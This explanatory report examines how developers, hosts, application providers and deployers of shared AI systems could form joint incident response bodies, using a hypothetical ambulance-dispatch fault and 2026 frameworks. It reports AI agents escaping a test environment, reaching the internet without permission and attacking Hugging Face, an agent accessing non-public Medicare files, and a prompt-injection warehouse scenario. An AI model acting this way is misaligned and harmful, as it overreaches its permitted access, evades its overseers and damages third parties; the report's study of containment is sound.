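# Joint incident response bodies for shared critical AI systems: membership, triggers and authority during manual fallback

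## The organisations behind a shared AI system

A shared critical AI system is one that several organisations depend on for a service whose interruption or error could cause serious harm. Often one company trains the model, another builds an application around it, a third runs the computers, and the organisations that answer to the public use the result. When the system fails, each of them holds part of the evidence and some of the controls. A joint incident response body is a standing or on-call group from these organisations that coordinates or directs their response. Incident response means containing an incident, limiting its harm and recovering from it. It differs from incident reporting, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines as formal notification to a designated authority. Few such bodies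 exist for AI, so most practical experience comes from air traffic control, electricity, nuclear power and finance.

### What each organisation can see and change

The developer trains the model and holds the weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), the training records and its own test results. It can release a new version, go back to an old one or withdraw the model. Depending on where the model runs, the developer may see very little of how it behaves in use. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs other companies' models through its Bedrock service. The developer delivers the model, and AWS copies it into accounts that only the Bedrock team operates. According to AWS, developers cannot access those accounts, so they cannot see the logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers.

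The host is the organisation whose computers run the model or the application. It sees load, errors and response times, and it can restart machines or cut off an account. Whether it also keeps the text of prompts and answers depends on the model. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and its staff may review them. Anthropic, which developed both models, makes that review a condition of access but does not receive the text. A customer who has not agreed to the review gets an error. For Claude Opus 4.8, also from Anthropic, AWS keeps no prompts or answers. After an incident, an investigator may therefore find that the host has up to 30 days of text or none.

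The provider builds and supplies the application that uses the model. It writes the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, connects the databases and tools, and can change all of these. As the host's customer, it can also turn on what AWS calls model invocation logging, which records the model's inputs and outputs. Anyone reconstructing an incident will probably need the provider's records most. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, lists the prompt, the answer, the model version, the documents the system looked up, the tools it used, and an identifier that links these entries across systems as items these records should contain. It also advises keeping the raw output, because the same prompt may not produce the same answer twice.

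The deployer uses the application to run a service and is accountable for it. It sees outcomes that the other three organisations usually do not, such as a parcel that went to the wrong place or a patient who waited too long. It controls the workflow, including who checks the system's output and whether staff use the system at all, but it can rarely change the model or the application.

These names are not standard. The Coalition for Secure AI groups model developers, agent developers and hosts together as "providers", and application developers and end organisations as "consumers", so the provider in the sense used here is a "consumer" in that framework. AWS calls the developer the "model provider". If a response plan requires "the provider" to suspend the system, three readers could take that to mean three different companies.

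One company can also fill two roles. Anthropic trains the Claude models and serves them through its own interface as well as through Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the company's search for three faults in the software that runs the models, which made some answers worse between August and early September 2025. One fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. It affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18 per cent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI.

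Anthropic's tests missed the problem, and its privacy controls limited which conversations its engineers could read. User complaints prompted the investigation, although at first the company could hardly distinguish them from ordinary feedback. It deployed a fix for the misrouting on 4 September, and the fix had fully reached Bedrock only by 18 September. The harm was bad answers rather than a failed emergency service. Still, a deployer on Bedrock could have checked its records that August, found almost nothing, and assured a deployer on Anthropic's own interface that the model was fine.

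### The stages of incident response

The usual reference for handling computer security incidents is Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2012 edition divided the work into four stages: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, whose lessons feed back into preparation. The 2025 edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), reorganises the work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which is treated as part of an organisation's general risk management. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. Improvement runs through all six, so that a team passes on lessons as it learns them instead of waiting for recovery to finish. Nelson, Rekhi and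 colleagues made the change because incidents used to be rare and were usually over in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months.

NIST wrote this guidance for each organisation's own response team and for cybersecurity incidents, as Nelson (2026) explained to a workshop in May 2026 in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. For outside suppliers, Nelson and colleagues want the contract to settle who does what, how information flows, and whether the supplier may act on the organisation's behalf, for instance by deactivating a service immediately. They also say a supplier may notice an attack before any single customer does, because it can compare events across customers. This advice is sound for one organisation and one supplier, but a system with three customers has three such contracts, and nothing guarantees that they are consistent.

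The other difficulty is that an AI system can do harm with no attacker involved. At the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed separating attacks on AI from harm caused by misuse or malfunction, and said that NIST planned a workstream for each. Recommendations on malfunctions were therefore still only planned in May 2026. Practitioners see some value in filling this gap. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked incident response playbooks suited to AI supply chains third for cost-effectiveness, but left the subject off their list of the ten most important priorities.

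### Observing and controlling an AI system

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (January 2026) keeps the four older stages and adds two measures for AI, observability and controllability. Observability is how well people can follow, in real time, the system's internal state, the basis for its decisions and the flow of data through it, which they need for detection and analysis. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of what the system does on its own, which they need for containment and recovery.

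Crossing the two measures gives four states, which the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) sets out in a grid:

| | People can control the system | People cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| People can observe the system | Ideal: they find the faulty part, isolate it and keep the rest running | Limited control: they watch the fault happen and cannot intervene |
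| People cannot observe it | Limited observation: they can halt the system but not find the cause, so they halt too much | Unmanaged: they can do neither, which is the most dangerous state |

Most of the practical advice concerns how much of the system to halt. Conventional containment works on fixed units such as a server, a network or a user account. An AI system's behaviour comes from the model, the data and outside services acting together, so the right unit is harder to pick. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends halting the smallest unit that will contain the incident. For an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, that could mean blocking one outside service, one module or the agent's ability to write to its memory, while everything else keeps running.

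The grid describes a system as if a single group observed and controlled it. A shared system can be in different states for different organisations at the same time. For a developer that can withdraw a model but reads none of its prompts, the system is in limited observation. For a provider that has complete logs but needs the customer's consent under its contract to switch anything off, it is in limited control. Better monitoring for one of them does not by itself help the other.

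### The warehouse scenario

The Approach Book illustrates the point with a hypothetical case. Company A develops a model, Company B provides an agent that uses it, and Company C, the deployer, uses the agent to plan production and carry out shipments. One of the outside reports the agent reads contains an indirect prompt injection, which is text planted in a document so that the model will treat it as an instruction. The warehouse line starts up in the middle of the night, and an unauthorised shipment leaves before C's staff notice.

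C investigates and gets nowhere, because it has too little information about the AI. It asks the other two. A answers that the model is normal. B answers that there was an unexpected command. The cause stays unknown, and C's management scales back its AI projects and returns to systems that people operate. (The summary edition gives the two answers the other way round, with the same result.)

Both answers could be true. A model that follows an instruction hidden in a report may pass every test its developer runs, and B had no reason to expect a shipping order from that source. But C needed to know which report the agent had read just before it placed the order, and neither answer included that. The book's other two hypothetical scenarios are similar. In one, an attacker alters an FAQ entry, and a call centre's AI starts telling customers that all returns are free. The developer finds the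 model normal, the provider finds nothing wrong in its training logs, and returned goods overwhelm the warehouse. In the other, mislabelled training data leads to bad business decisions, and the provider lacks the logs that would show where the labels came from.

Each scenario has a second version in which things go well. In the warehouse, an "incident response AI" reads the agent's logs, detects the abnormal command and blocks the shipment while other operations continue. The Japan AI Safety Institute invented these cases to explain its framework, so they are not evidence that it works. The cases also leave the decision to software, and it is unclear which of the three companies authorised that software to stop C's shipments. The institute suggests a common protocol for deciding what to stop and how to recover, but as something for the future.

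### An invented example: ambulance dispatch

The rest of this discussion uses an invented case. Three neighbouring ambulance services, C1, C2 and C3, use the same dispatch assistant. A call-taker types notes while the caller talks. The assistant proposes a priority and an ambulance to send, and a dispatcher accepts or overrides the proposal. Provider B built the assistant on a language model from developer A, and host H runs both. Each service has a contract with B, and B has contracts with A and H. The services have no contract with A or H, and none with one another about the assistant, although they take each other's overflow calls on busy nights.

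| Organisation | What it sees | What it does not see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Weights, training records, its own test results | The notes, the proposals, the calls | The model version, for all of A's customers |
| Provider B | Notes, proposals and overrides at all three services; the model version in use | When the ambulance arrived and how the patient fared | The assistant or one of its functions, for one service or for all three |
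| Host H | Load, errors, response times | Whether a proposal was right | The machines, and with them the assistant at all three services |
| Services C1, C2 and C3 | Their own calls, arrival times and patients | The other services' calls; how the assistant reached a proposal | The assistant in their own control room |

Suppose A releases a new version of the model and B adopts it. The new version ranks some breathing complaints too low when the call-taker uses a certain abbreviation. Staff at C1 use the abbreviation constantly, staff at C2 occasionally, and staff at C3 never. Within two days, three of C1's ambulances have reached very sick patients late. C2 has had one late arrival, which a supervisor blamed on traffic. H's screens show nothing unusual, and the new version passed A's tests before release. B's logs contain all the bad proposals, but they are hard to tell from good ones without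 knowing what happened to the patients.

Any of the six organisations could now stop at least part of the service, but doing so would have drawbacks. C1 can turn the assistant off in its own control room, which protects its own patients but not C2's. B can turn it off everywhere, but then three control rooms switch to radio and paper in the same hour, when each might otherwise have relied on its neighbours for overflow. If A withdraws the version, customers who have nothing to do with ambulances lose it too. H could shut down the machines, but it sees nothing on its screens that would give it a reason to.

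They may have to choose before anyone knows the cause. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works for the US intelligence agencies, warned that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. It advised that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering among other things who takes part in the response and who makes the decisions. A single company can write such a plan by itself, but C1 cannot write one for the dispatch assistant because the answers depend on five other organisations. The plan would need to cover whom C1's duty manager should call on Wednesday and what signal should prompt the call, given that one late ambulance is ordinary and three might be too. It would also need to cover who may stop the assistant and for which of the services, and who runs dispatch across the three areas and decides which calls can wait while it is off.

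## Kinds of joint incident response body

Joint bodies differ most in what they may do once an incident has begun. An advisory body gives its members information or recommendations and leaves every decision to them. A coordinating body helps its members work from the same facts and agree who does what, though any of them may decline. A directing body can give instructions that its members must follow, either under an agreement they signed or by law. One body may combine these roles, for example by directing the order in which services switch to manual work but only advising its members on what to tell the public.

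The six organisations behind the dispatch assistant could set up any of these bodies with the same people in it. The differences would appear once C1 had reported its three late ambulances:

| The body may | What it does with C1's report | What C2 may do in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Warns all three services that the new version seems to rank some breathing complaints too low | Ignore the warning |
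| Coordinate | Compares B's logs with the services' arrival times, and proposes that C1 go over to radio and paper first while C2 and C3 take its overflow | Refuse the overflow, or switch off at the same moment as C1 |
| Direct | Orders that sequence | Comply, or use whatever right to object the agreement gives it |

### Response, sharing and reporting

In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, distinguished incident response from information sharing and reporting. Information sharing is continuous and runs in every direction, mostly before anything has gone wrong. Reporting begins only when an event crosses a defined threshold, and it is usually a legal duty. Response takes place in real time, often before anyone understands the event. The Forum warned that an institution able to receive reports may still lack the people and procedures to act on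 them, which a duty to report does not supply.

Companies will also share less if taking part in a forum exposes them to a reporting duty, so the Forum advised designers to keep sharing and reporting separate. It thought voluntary sharing generally suits near misses and early warnings better than mandatory reporting does. C2's single late ambulance, for example, would probably never meet a reporting threshold, but anyone trying to establish how far the fault had spread would want to know about it.

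The Frontier Model Forum wrote that the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams mainly lead the response. Outside lawyers, forensic consultants and security contractors may support them and, in serious cases, so may government agencies or sector bodies. This arrangement suits the theft of a model or a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), because the developer then has most of the evidence and the means to fix the problem. It is less suitable for a fault in the dispatch assistant, which developer A might well be the last to learn of. The Forum listed "affected parties" among those who take part in a response but did not describe what they would do.

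### Sharing centres and forums

The simplest kind of joint body shares information among its members. In US infrastructure, this is usually an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) describes ISACs as central data-sharing hubs for the owners and operators of sectors such as water, finance and healthcare. Such a centre needs a secure channel, rules on what recipients may do with the material, and analysts who can recognise when unusual reports from two members concern the same threat. It can warn everyone quickly, but each member decides how to respond.

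The best documented AI example is the agreement that the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. Six companies have taken part in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information about vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data; threats, meaning attempts to gain access to models or tamper with them; and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The agreement also lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security. The Forum built legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

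Incident response is one of the nine uses, but only in the sense that each company may use what it learns to strengthen its own response plans in advance, by working out procedures and countermeasures for particular threats. If developer A found the fault in its new version, it could perhaps tell the other developers about it as a flaw that compromises a model's "intended functionality". Provider B and the ambulance services are not members, so they have no way to hear of it under the agreement. The Forum reported that the first year of sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms, but its brief includes no examples that would let an outsider judge the claim.

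Any sharing arrangement also depends on a member noticing a problem and deciding to report it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other AI firms then publicly disclosed further agent breakouts, often weeks or months later and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The companies may have told one another sooner, but a forum whose members waited that long to report problems could not help with a fault that is currently delaying ambulances.

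### Coordination cells

A coordination cell is a small group that forms when an incident begins and disbands when it ends. For the dispatch assistant, it would need a person on call at each of the six organisations, a chair, and a shared record of what each member knows and has done. It would also need a way to give the same analyst both B's logs and the services' arrival times. The chair can ask for evidence, propose a division of work and follow up on what people have promised. The members act through their own staff and under their own authority.

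The closest AI example in the United States is the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in January 2025. CISA produced it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and other governments, and tried out the playbook's ideas in two exercises. The playbook is for AI providers, developers and adopters, not only the companies that train models.

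The process starts when a partner that has found an incident or a vulnerability chooses to share it. The playbook explains how to share the information, what protections apply to it and what actions CISA may take afterwards, so a company can see in advance what its report could lead to. CISA (2025) urged partners to build these steps into their own response procedures and to suggest improvements. Nothing in CISA's description obliges any other company to act. CISA can serve as a hub through which several organisations coordinate, but a standing cell with named members for one particular AI system would be a further step.

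The playbook also covers fewer kinds of event than its title might suggest. In their NIST workshop slides, Raunak and Cihon took their working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident from the playbook: an occurrence that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of systems connected with it, or of the information they hold. The hidden instruction in the Japanese warehouse scenario would meet this definition, but the dispatch fault would not, because nobody acted without authority. The process could therefore exclude the ambulance services even if they met every condition for needing a joint response.

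ISO/IEC 27035-4, the part of the international standard for managing information security incidents that deals with coordination, is also limited to security incidents. It gives guidelines for organisations that handle an incident together, covering how outside cooperation affects each organisation's internal incident management, how an organisation can adapt to it, and what a coordinating team should do. Such a team is optional, and organisations may also coordinate directly. The guidance would transfer fairly easily to malfunctions, because the practical problems of contact, trust and shared evidence are much the same. The standard is voluntary and gives no organisation authority over another.

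In UK finance, a standing body called the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) does much of this work before an incident. It brings financial firms together with the authorities, and the Bank of England and the trade association UK Finance chair it jointly. Its members prepare common plans and guidance, including a framework for how the sector should respond when a disruption affects many firms at once. Firms adopt the guidance voluntarily. Some of the participating authorities can compel firms to act, but they do so under their own statutory powers, not through the group. The ambulance services could copy the meetings and shared plans more easily than the regulatory powers, because an authority that oversees ambulance services is unlikely to have similar power over a model developer or a hosting company.

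### Unified command

Unified command comes from the National Incident Management System, the framework that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency maintains for emergencies of all kinds. One incident commander normally runs a response, but when several agencies have legal responsibility for the same event, each names a commander and they run the response jointly. This could happen when a chemical fire on a county boundary involves two fire services, the police and an environmental agency. The commanders agree on one set of objectives and approve one incident action plan for each fixed period. A single operations chief carries out the plan with crews from all the agencies. Each agency keeps its own legal authority and remains responsible for its own people and equipment.

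This is a form of direction, although no agency can order another to accept an objective. Once the commanders have approved the plan, crews follow it without waiting for separate instructions from their own headquarters. Getting the commanders to agree is the difficult step. If they cannot agree, nobody is in overall charge, and the agencies may go back to responding separately.

The three ambulance services would fit the pattern well, because each has a public duty to the patients in its area and has crews and vehicles that a joint plan could use. A plan for the first four hours might set one objective, to keep the wait for the most urgent calls within an agreed limit in all three areas, and appoint one operations lead to move ambulances across the boundaries.

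The three companies fit unified command less well, because it assumes that every partner already has a responsibility for the emergency and the authority to commit resources to it. B can switch the assistant off but has no legal duty of its own towards the callers, and A and H have even less connection with them. For a developer or a host, the members would have to create equivalent responsibility and authority by contract. Alternatively, the companies could attend as technical advisers and leave command to the services, but the services' plan would then depend on switches they do not control.

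### Whether a joint body should direct

The best reason to let a body direct its members is that choices that are sensible for each member can be bad for the group. If all three ambulance services switch off the shared system in the same hour, none can take another's overflow. A coordinating chair can propose that they take turns, but the duty manager at C2 answers for C2's patients and may well refuse to go last. The three services could settle the order in advance and give someone the right to start the sequence, so that nobody has to negotiate by telephone while calls are waiting.

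Speed gives less reason than it first appears to prefer a body led by a director over one that needs its members' agreement. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, participants at the NIST workshop of May 2026 warned that automated attacks and failures of AI agents may unfold faster than human responders can react. Waiting for a director to pick up the phone, read the evidence and issue an order is then almost as much of a problem as waiting for six organisations to agree. Whoever controls a switch can act sooner than any group, so requiring a joint body's approval for the first emergency action could make things worse. A joint body of either kind has more to contribute in the hours and days that follow, when its members must share out scarce staff and decide what to check.

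Accountability can also be used to argue for or against a single director. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a closed discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries in December 2025, reports that confidentiality clauses typically keep developers and deployers from each other's data. This helps explain why every party can plausibly claim that the trouble began elsewhere, as in the warehouse scenario. With a single director and a written order, investigators could at least establish who decided what during the response. But the experts were discussing responsibility for causing harm. They recommended that governments set minimum duties, including incident response, for each role, and a government could do that without putting anyone in command of the others.

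A directing body can also make it unclear who is accountable. Suppose it orders all three services to stop using the assistant, over C3's objection. The assistant has been working properly at C3, but a patient there now waits too long because dispatch by radio is slower. C3 is still answerable for its service, even though the person who gave the order may work for B. An agreement would have to specify beforehand who is accountable for such a delay. Under a coordinating body there would be hardly any doubt, since C3 would have made its own choice.

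The hardest obstacle for a private group is its lack of legal power. Without a statute, its orders bind only those who have agreed to obey them, and the ambulance services have no contract with A or H. Even a signed agreement has limits in an emergency, because a court may not award damages for a breach until months after the ambulances were delayed. A might also refuse to sign, because an order to withdraw its model version could force it to break commitments to its other customers. A coordinating body avoids most of these problems and can begin with little more than a contact list and an agreed chair.

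Coordination is probably enough for the technical repair, because A, B and H all want the fault fixed and each controls its own part of the system. Giving a body the power to direct members is more justified for a few decisions where their interests conflict and delay causes harm, such as the order in which the services switch to manual work. The members could give the body authority over those decisions alone and have it rely on persuasion for the rest. No AI body has published results from such an arrangement, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on practice in other fields.

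### The AI bodies of late 2026

Going by their published plans, none of the AI bodies that existed or were in preparation by mid-November 2026 can direct a response by several organisations to a failing AI system. Most exchange information or write standards, and nearly all the current activity is in the United States.

The federal government has been planning an ISAC for AI since July 2025, when President Trump's AI Action Plan called for one. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an infrastructure sector. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo on the centre was still circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline. Nextgov reported that he wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had and to strike the right balance between government and industry leadership. The centre does not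 appear to have launched since. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* had already argued for using the existing centres instead. The choice affects who hears a warning first, but under either plan the body would pass on threat information and leave the response to others.

Another body already calls itself the AI-ISAC, which could confuse someone looking for help. It announced its launch in October 2025, four months before Andersen described the federal centre as unfinished, and it appears to be private. Its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), claims no authority over members but offers them round-the-clock security intelligence and response tools.

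NIST's plans are closer to joint response. After the May workshop, the agency set out its next steps in Internal Report 8621. According to MeriTalk, NIST intends to set up an SI Incident Management Community of Interest (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI). Its members would exchange lessons, hold exercises and help choose topics for guidance. In a separate Task Group 8, organisations that build and test highly capable agents would discuss monitoring and containment. The recommendations on misuse and malfunction may appear as a second part of NIST's revised incident response guidance, and would be the agency's first to apply to the dispatch fault. The road map has no deadlines, and the community would have no operational role in an incident.

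OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was developing a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed sources who expected the body to launch at the end of the year or in early 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the companies modelled it on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, and at first wanted federal oversight.

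*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same report by 李, lists the planned tasks more fully. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The list does not include running a response. Stan adds that the planners had not set out what enforcement powers the authority would have, so it could acquire some. Even then, its rules would apply to companies that develop frontier models, but the ambulance services would also need cooperation from B and H.

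The White House accord that Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 does not provide for joint work on a live incident. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the one-page document is voluntary and carries no penalties. It commits each company to internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of its board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to discuss standards and best practices, which is useful groundwork for a forum.

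The federal programme with the most day-to-day operational work is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House created by executive order. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, and companies take part voluntarily. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes how Gold Eagle takes in reports of software vulnerabilities that AI models have discovered, checks them, removes duplicates and passes the valid ones to the people who can fix them. It also coordinates scanning so that organisations do not search the same software at once, and helps prioritise patches. Gold Eagle shows that government and industry can coordinate repairs across many organisations, at least when the problem is a software flaw with an identifiable owner. It was not designed for errors such as a language model misjudging an abbreviation.

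Infrastructure operators have wider forums in which AI is one subject among several. T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response* describes the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, in which nearly 50 companies from six sectors identify shared vulnerabilities and study how their sectors depend on one another. CISA set up a framework of councils called ANCHOR-CI to expand information sharing and coordination, as Edwards reported in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (2026). The framework it replaced protected participants from liability when they discussed incidents in a group, but the new charter omits that protection. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the organization's chief security officer, Errol Weiss, raises the concern that legal exposure keeps companies from talking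 about sensitive incidents.

A White House task force of advisers on AI has taken up part of this problem. At its meeting on 12 November 2026, members discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents. CNA reported that they also discussed ways for infrastructure operators to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. CISA, the agency that already works with those operators, had been absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could stumble without CISA. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which legally protects companies that monitor their systems for threats and underpins much of their information sharing, was due to expire in December.

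## Who must be a member

An organisation belongs in the joint body for a shared AI system if it can stop or change part of the system, holds evidence that the others need, must keep the service running, or has legal power over whether the service may run. This rule comes from reasoning about what a response requires, and no AI body has published results from using it. The AI incidents of summer 2026 allow a partial check, because they left a fairly good record of which organisations knew what, and when.

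### The four conditions

The group should include whoever has control over the system, even partial control. Otherwise it has to ask an outsider to act, and the outsider will want an explanation first. In the dispatch example, B might turn off the proposed priorities and leave the proposed ambulances on, and A could offer the previous model version, which might end the fault without a shutdown. An organisation that can change the system can also hinder the investigation. If A patched the model on Wednesday without telling anyone, B and the services could spend Thursday looking for a fault that no longer existed.

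Some organisations have no switch but must be members because they hold the record that explains the fault. Almost everyone has some evidence, so a record should count only if it could change a decision during the incident and the members have no other way to get it. A family's complaint about a late ambulance would rarely qualify, since the service already has the arrival time. The results of A's tests on the old model version would qualify, because B needs them to judge whether going back to that version is safe.

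Organisations responsible for keeping the service running must be members, even if they know nothing about the cause of the incident. C2 has had one late arrival and can say little about the model, but its dispatchers do the assistant's work when the assistant is off. Without C2 on the call, the others could agree to a shutdown on Friday night, when C2 is two dispatchers short.

Legal power here means only power over whether the service may run, stop or return to AI operation, such as a health regulator's power to forbid the assistant. Members who ignored that regulator might agree on a plan and have to abandon it the same day. The power to punish someone afterwards does not count. A prosecutor may have a strong interest in the incident, but ordinarily has no say in how C1 dispatches ambulances while it is going on.

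Unified command uses a narrower criterion. An agency joins if it has jurisdictional authority, meaning legal power over the place or the subject, or functional responsibility for part of the response, such as fighting the fire. These roughly match legal power and the duty to keep a service running. The criterion can leave out control because the agency with the responsibility usually has the means as well, as when a fire service brings its own engines. In a shared AI system, different organizations hold the responsibility and the means, so the membership test adds control and evidence. The drawback is that this admits companies with no duty to the callers, and the services could not assume that A would put their patients ahead of its other customers.

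### The test applied to ambulance dispatch

The conditions also suggest each organisation's role. Organisations with control or a duty to keep the service running are core members, and they take part in every call and decision. Those with only evidence or expertise are on-call specialists, who join only while the chair needs them. Observers hear what the core members hear and may speak, but do not take part in decisions. An organisation whose only claim is legal power would normally start as an observer.

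The table applies this to the six organisations and to three more that a dispatch incident could plausibly involve:

| Organisation | Conditions it meets | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Services C1, C2 and C3 | Control of their own control rooms; arrival times and patients; duty to answer calls | Core |
| Provider B | Control of the assistant at all three services; logs | Core |
| Developer A | Control of the model version; test results | Core |
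| Host H | Control of the machines; error records | Core, but free to leave the call once it has ruled out a hardware fault |
| A contractor that tested the new version for A | Evidence | On call |
| The regulator of ambulance services | Legal power | Observer, until a decision needs its consent |
| C4, a neighbouring service that takes overflow but does not use the assistant | Duty to answer calls | Observer, or core if the plan relies on its ambulances |

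C4's membership is the hardest to decide. It has no connection with the AI system and would not appear on any list of B's customers. But if three control rooms switch to radio and paper, some of their calls will end up with C4, so it needs at least a warning.

The test leaves out contracts because, if they decided membership, the services would speak to A only through B, which has its own reasons to care how A's part in the fault looks.

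### How the Coalition for Secure AI divides the duties

The Coalition for Secure AI starts from duties rather than membership. It makes "providers" (A and H in the dispatch example) responsible for the base model's robustness and safety training, the security of the machines that run it, and standard guardrails. "Consumers" (B and the three services) manage the prompts and the material that reaches the model, the application's filters, compliance, and incident detection.

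This split is reasonable for security work and puts detection close to the people who see the results. In the dispatch example, however, B and the services can detect problems only by combining their records. Neither list of duties includes warning the application's other customers or running the service while the AI is off. C2 would therefore learn about C1's late ambulances only if someone chose to tell it.

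The Coalition offers a sample matrix for decisions inside one organisation and advises readers to adapt it. In the row for taking a model offline, an incident commander is accountable for the decision, an AI engineer carries it out, lawyers advise beforehand and communications staff are told. That row does not work across six organisations, because a commander at C1 could be accountable for a withdrawal that only an engineer at A, who does not work for C1, can carry out. The members would need a matrix with a column for each organisation, and would have to start by filling in the row for taking the model offline.

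The Coalition's list of response team members is more directly useful. It includes engineers who know the model, data scientists, security analysts with some knowledge of AI, lawyers, communications specialists and "business stakeholders". Dispatchers would come under that last, rather vague heading, although they would be the ones doing the AI's work during manual fallback.

### Hugging Face: a victim that nobody could have listed

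The hardest test of the rule is an organisation with no part in the AI system. Hugging Face had no role in the evaluation during which OpenAI's agents attacked it between 11 and 13 July 2026. Together, three accounts establish what each company knew: Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which takes its timeline from an OpenAI conference talk.

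| Date | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | Nothing |
| 5 July | Security staff opened an incident after an outage; those in charge did not know the significance of the messages | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Not that its agents were attacking Hugging Face | It detected the intrusion early in the week of 13 July |
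| 16 July | It read of the attack and contacted Hugging Face about its effects, not knowing the agents were its own | It published its notice, without knowing which model was behind the attack |
| 19 July | An alert revealed suspicious activity on its own network | No change |
| 20 July | It asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learned that they had already been revoked because of the attack, and recognised its own agents | It learned who was responsible |
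| 21 July | It announced its involvement | |

For four days, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and OpenAI had the records that could identify the attacker, but the companies had not connected the two. They did so by accident, during a routine request about credentials. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by itself, so the delay probably did little to prolong the attack. The same delay could matter a great deal if the victim could not stop the harm alone.

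Hugging Face meets three of the conditions. It controlled its own servers, held evidence that OpenAI lacked and had a platform to keep running. But nobody could have listed it as a member in June, because nobody knew the agents would go there. A joint body therefore needs a way to admit a temporary member within hours and a contact point that outsiders can find.

The rule also helps decide which victims need only be notified. In updates to its July statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. The agents used one as a relay and another to store data, so the owners of those two accounts may well have held records that investigators needed. The agents only read from the other two, so notifying their owners was probably enough.

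In late May and early July, OpenAI had the relevant knowledge, but the people running the July response did not. OpenAI's representative on a joint body would probably have been someone from the security side who could not have reported the messages either. A representative therefore needs the authority to question any team in their own organization and get an answer the same day.

### The Medicare portal: the right organisations in the wrong order

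On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files behind an Australian website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, did not notice. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to papers tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

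The email went to an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. On 15 September, after a weekend, the agency confirmed the vulnerability, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the site offline. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

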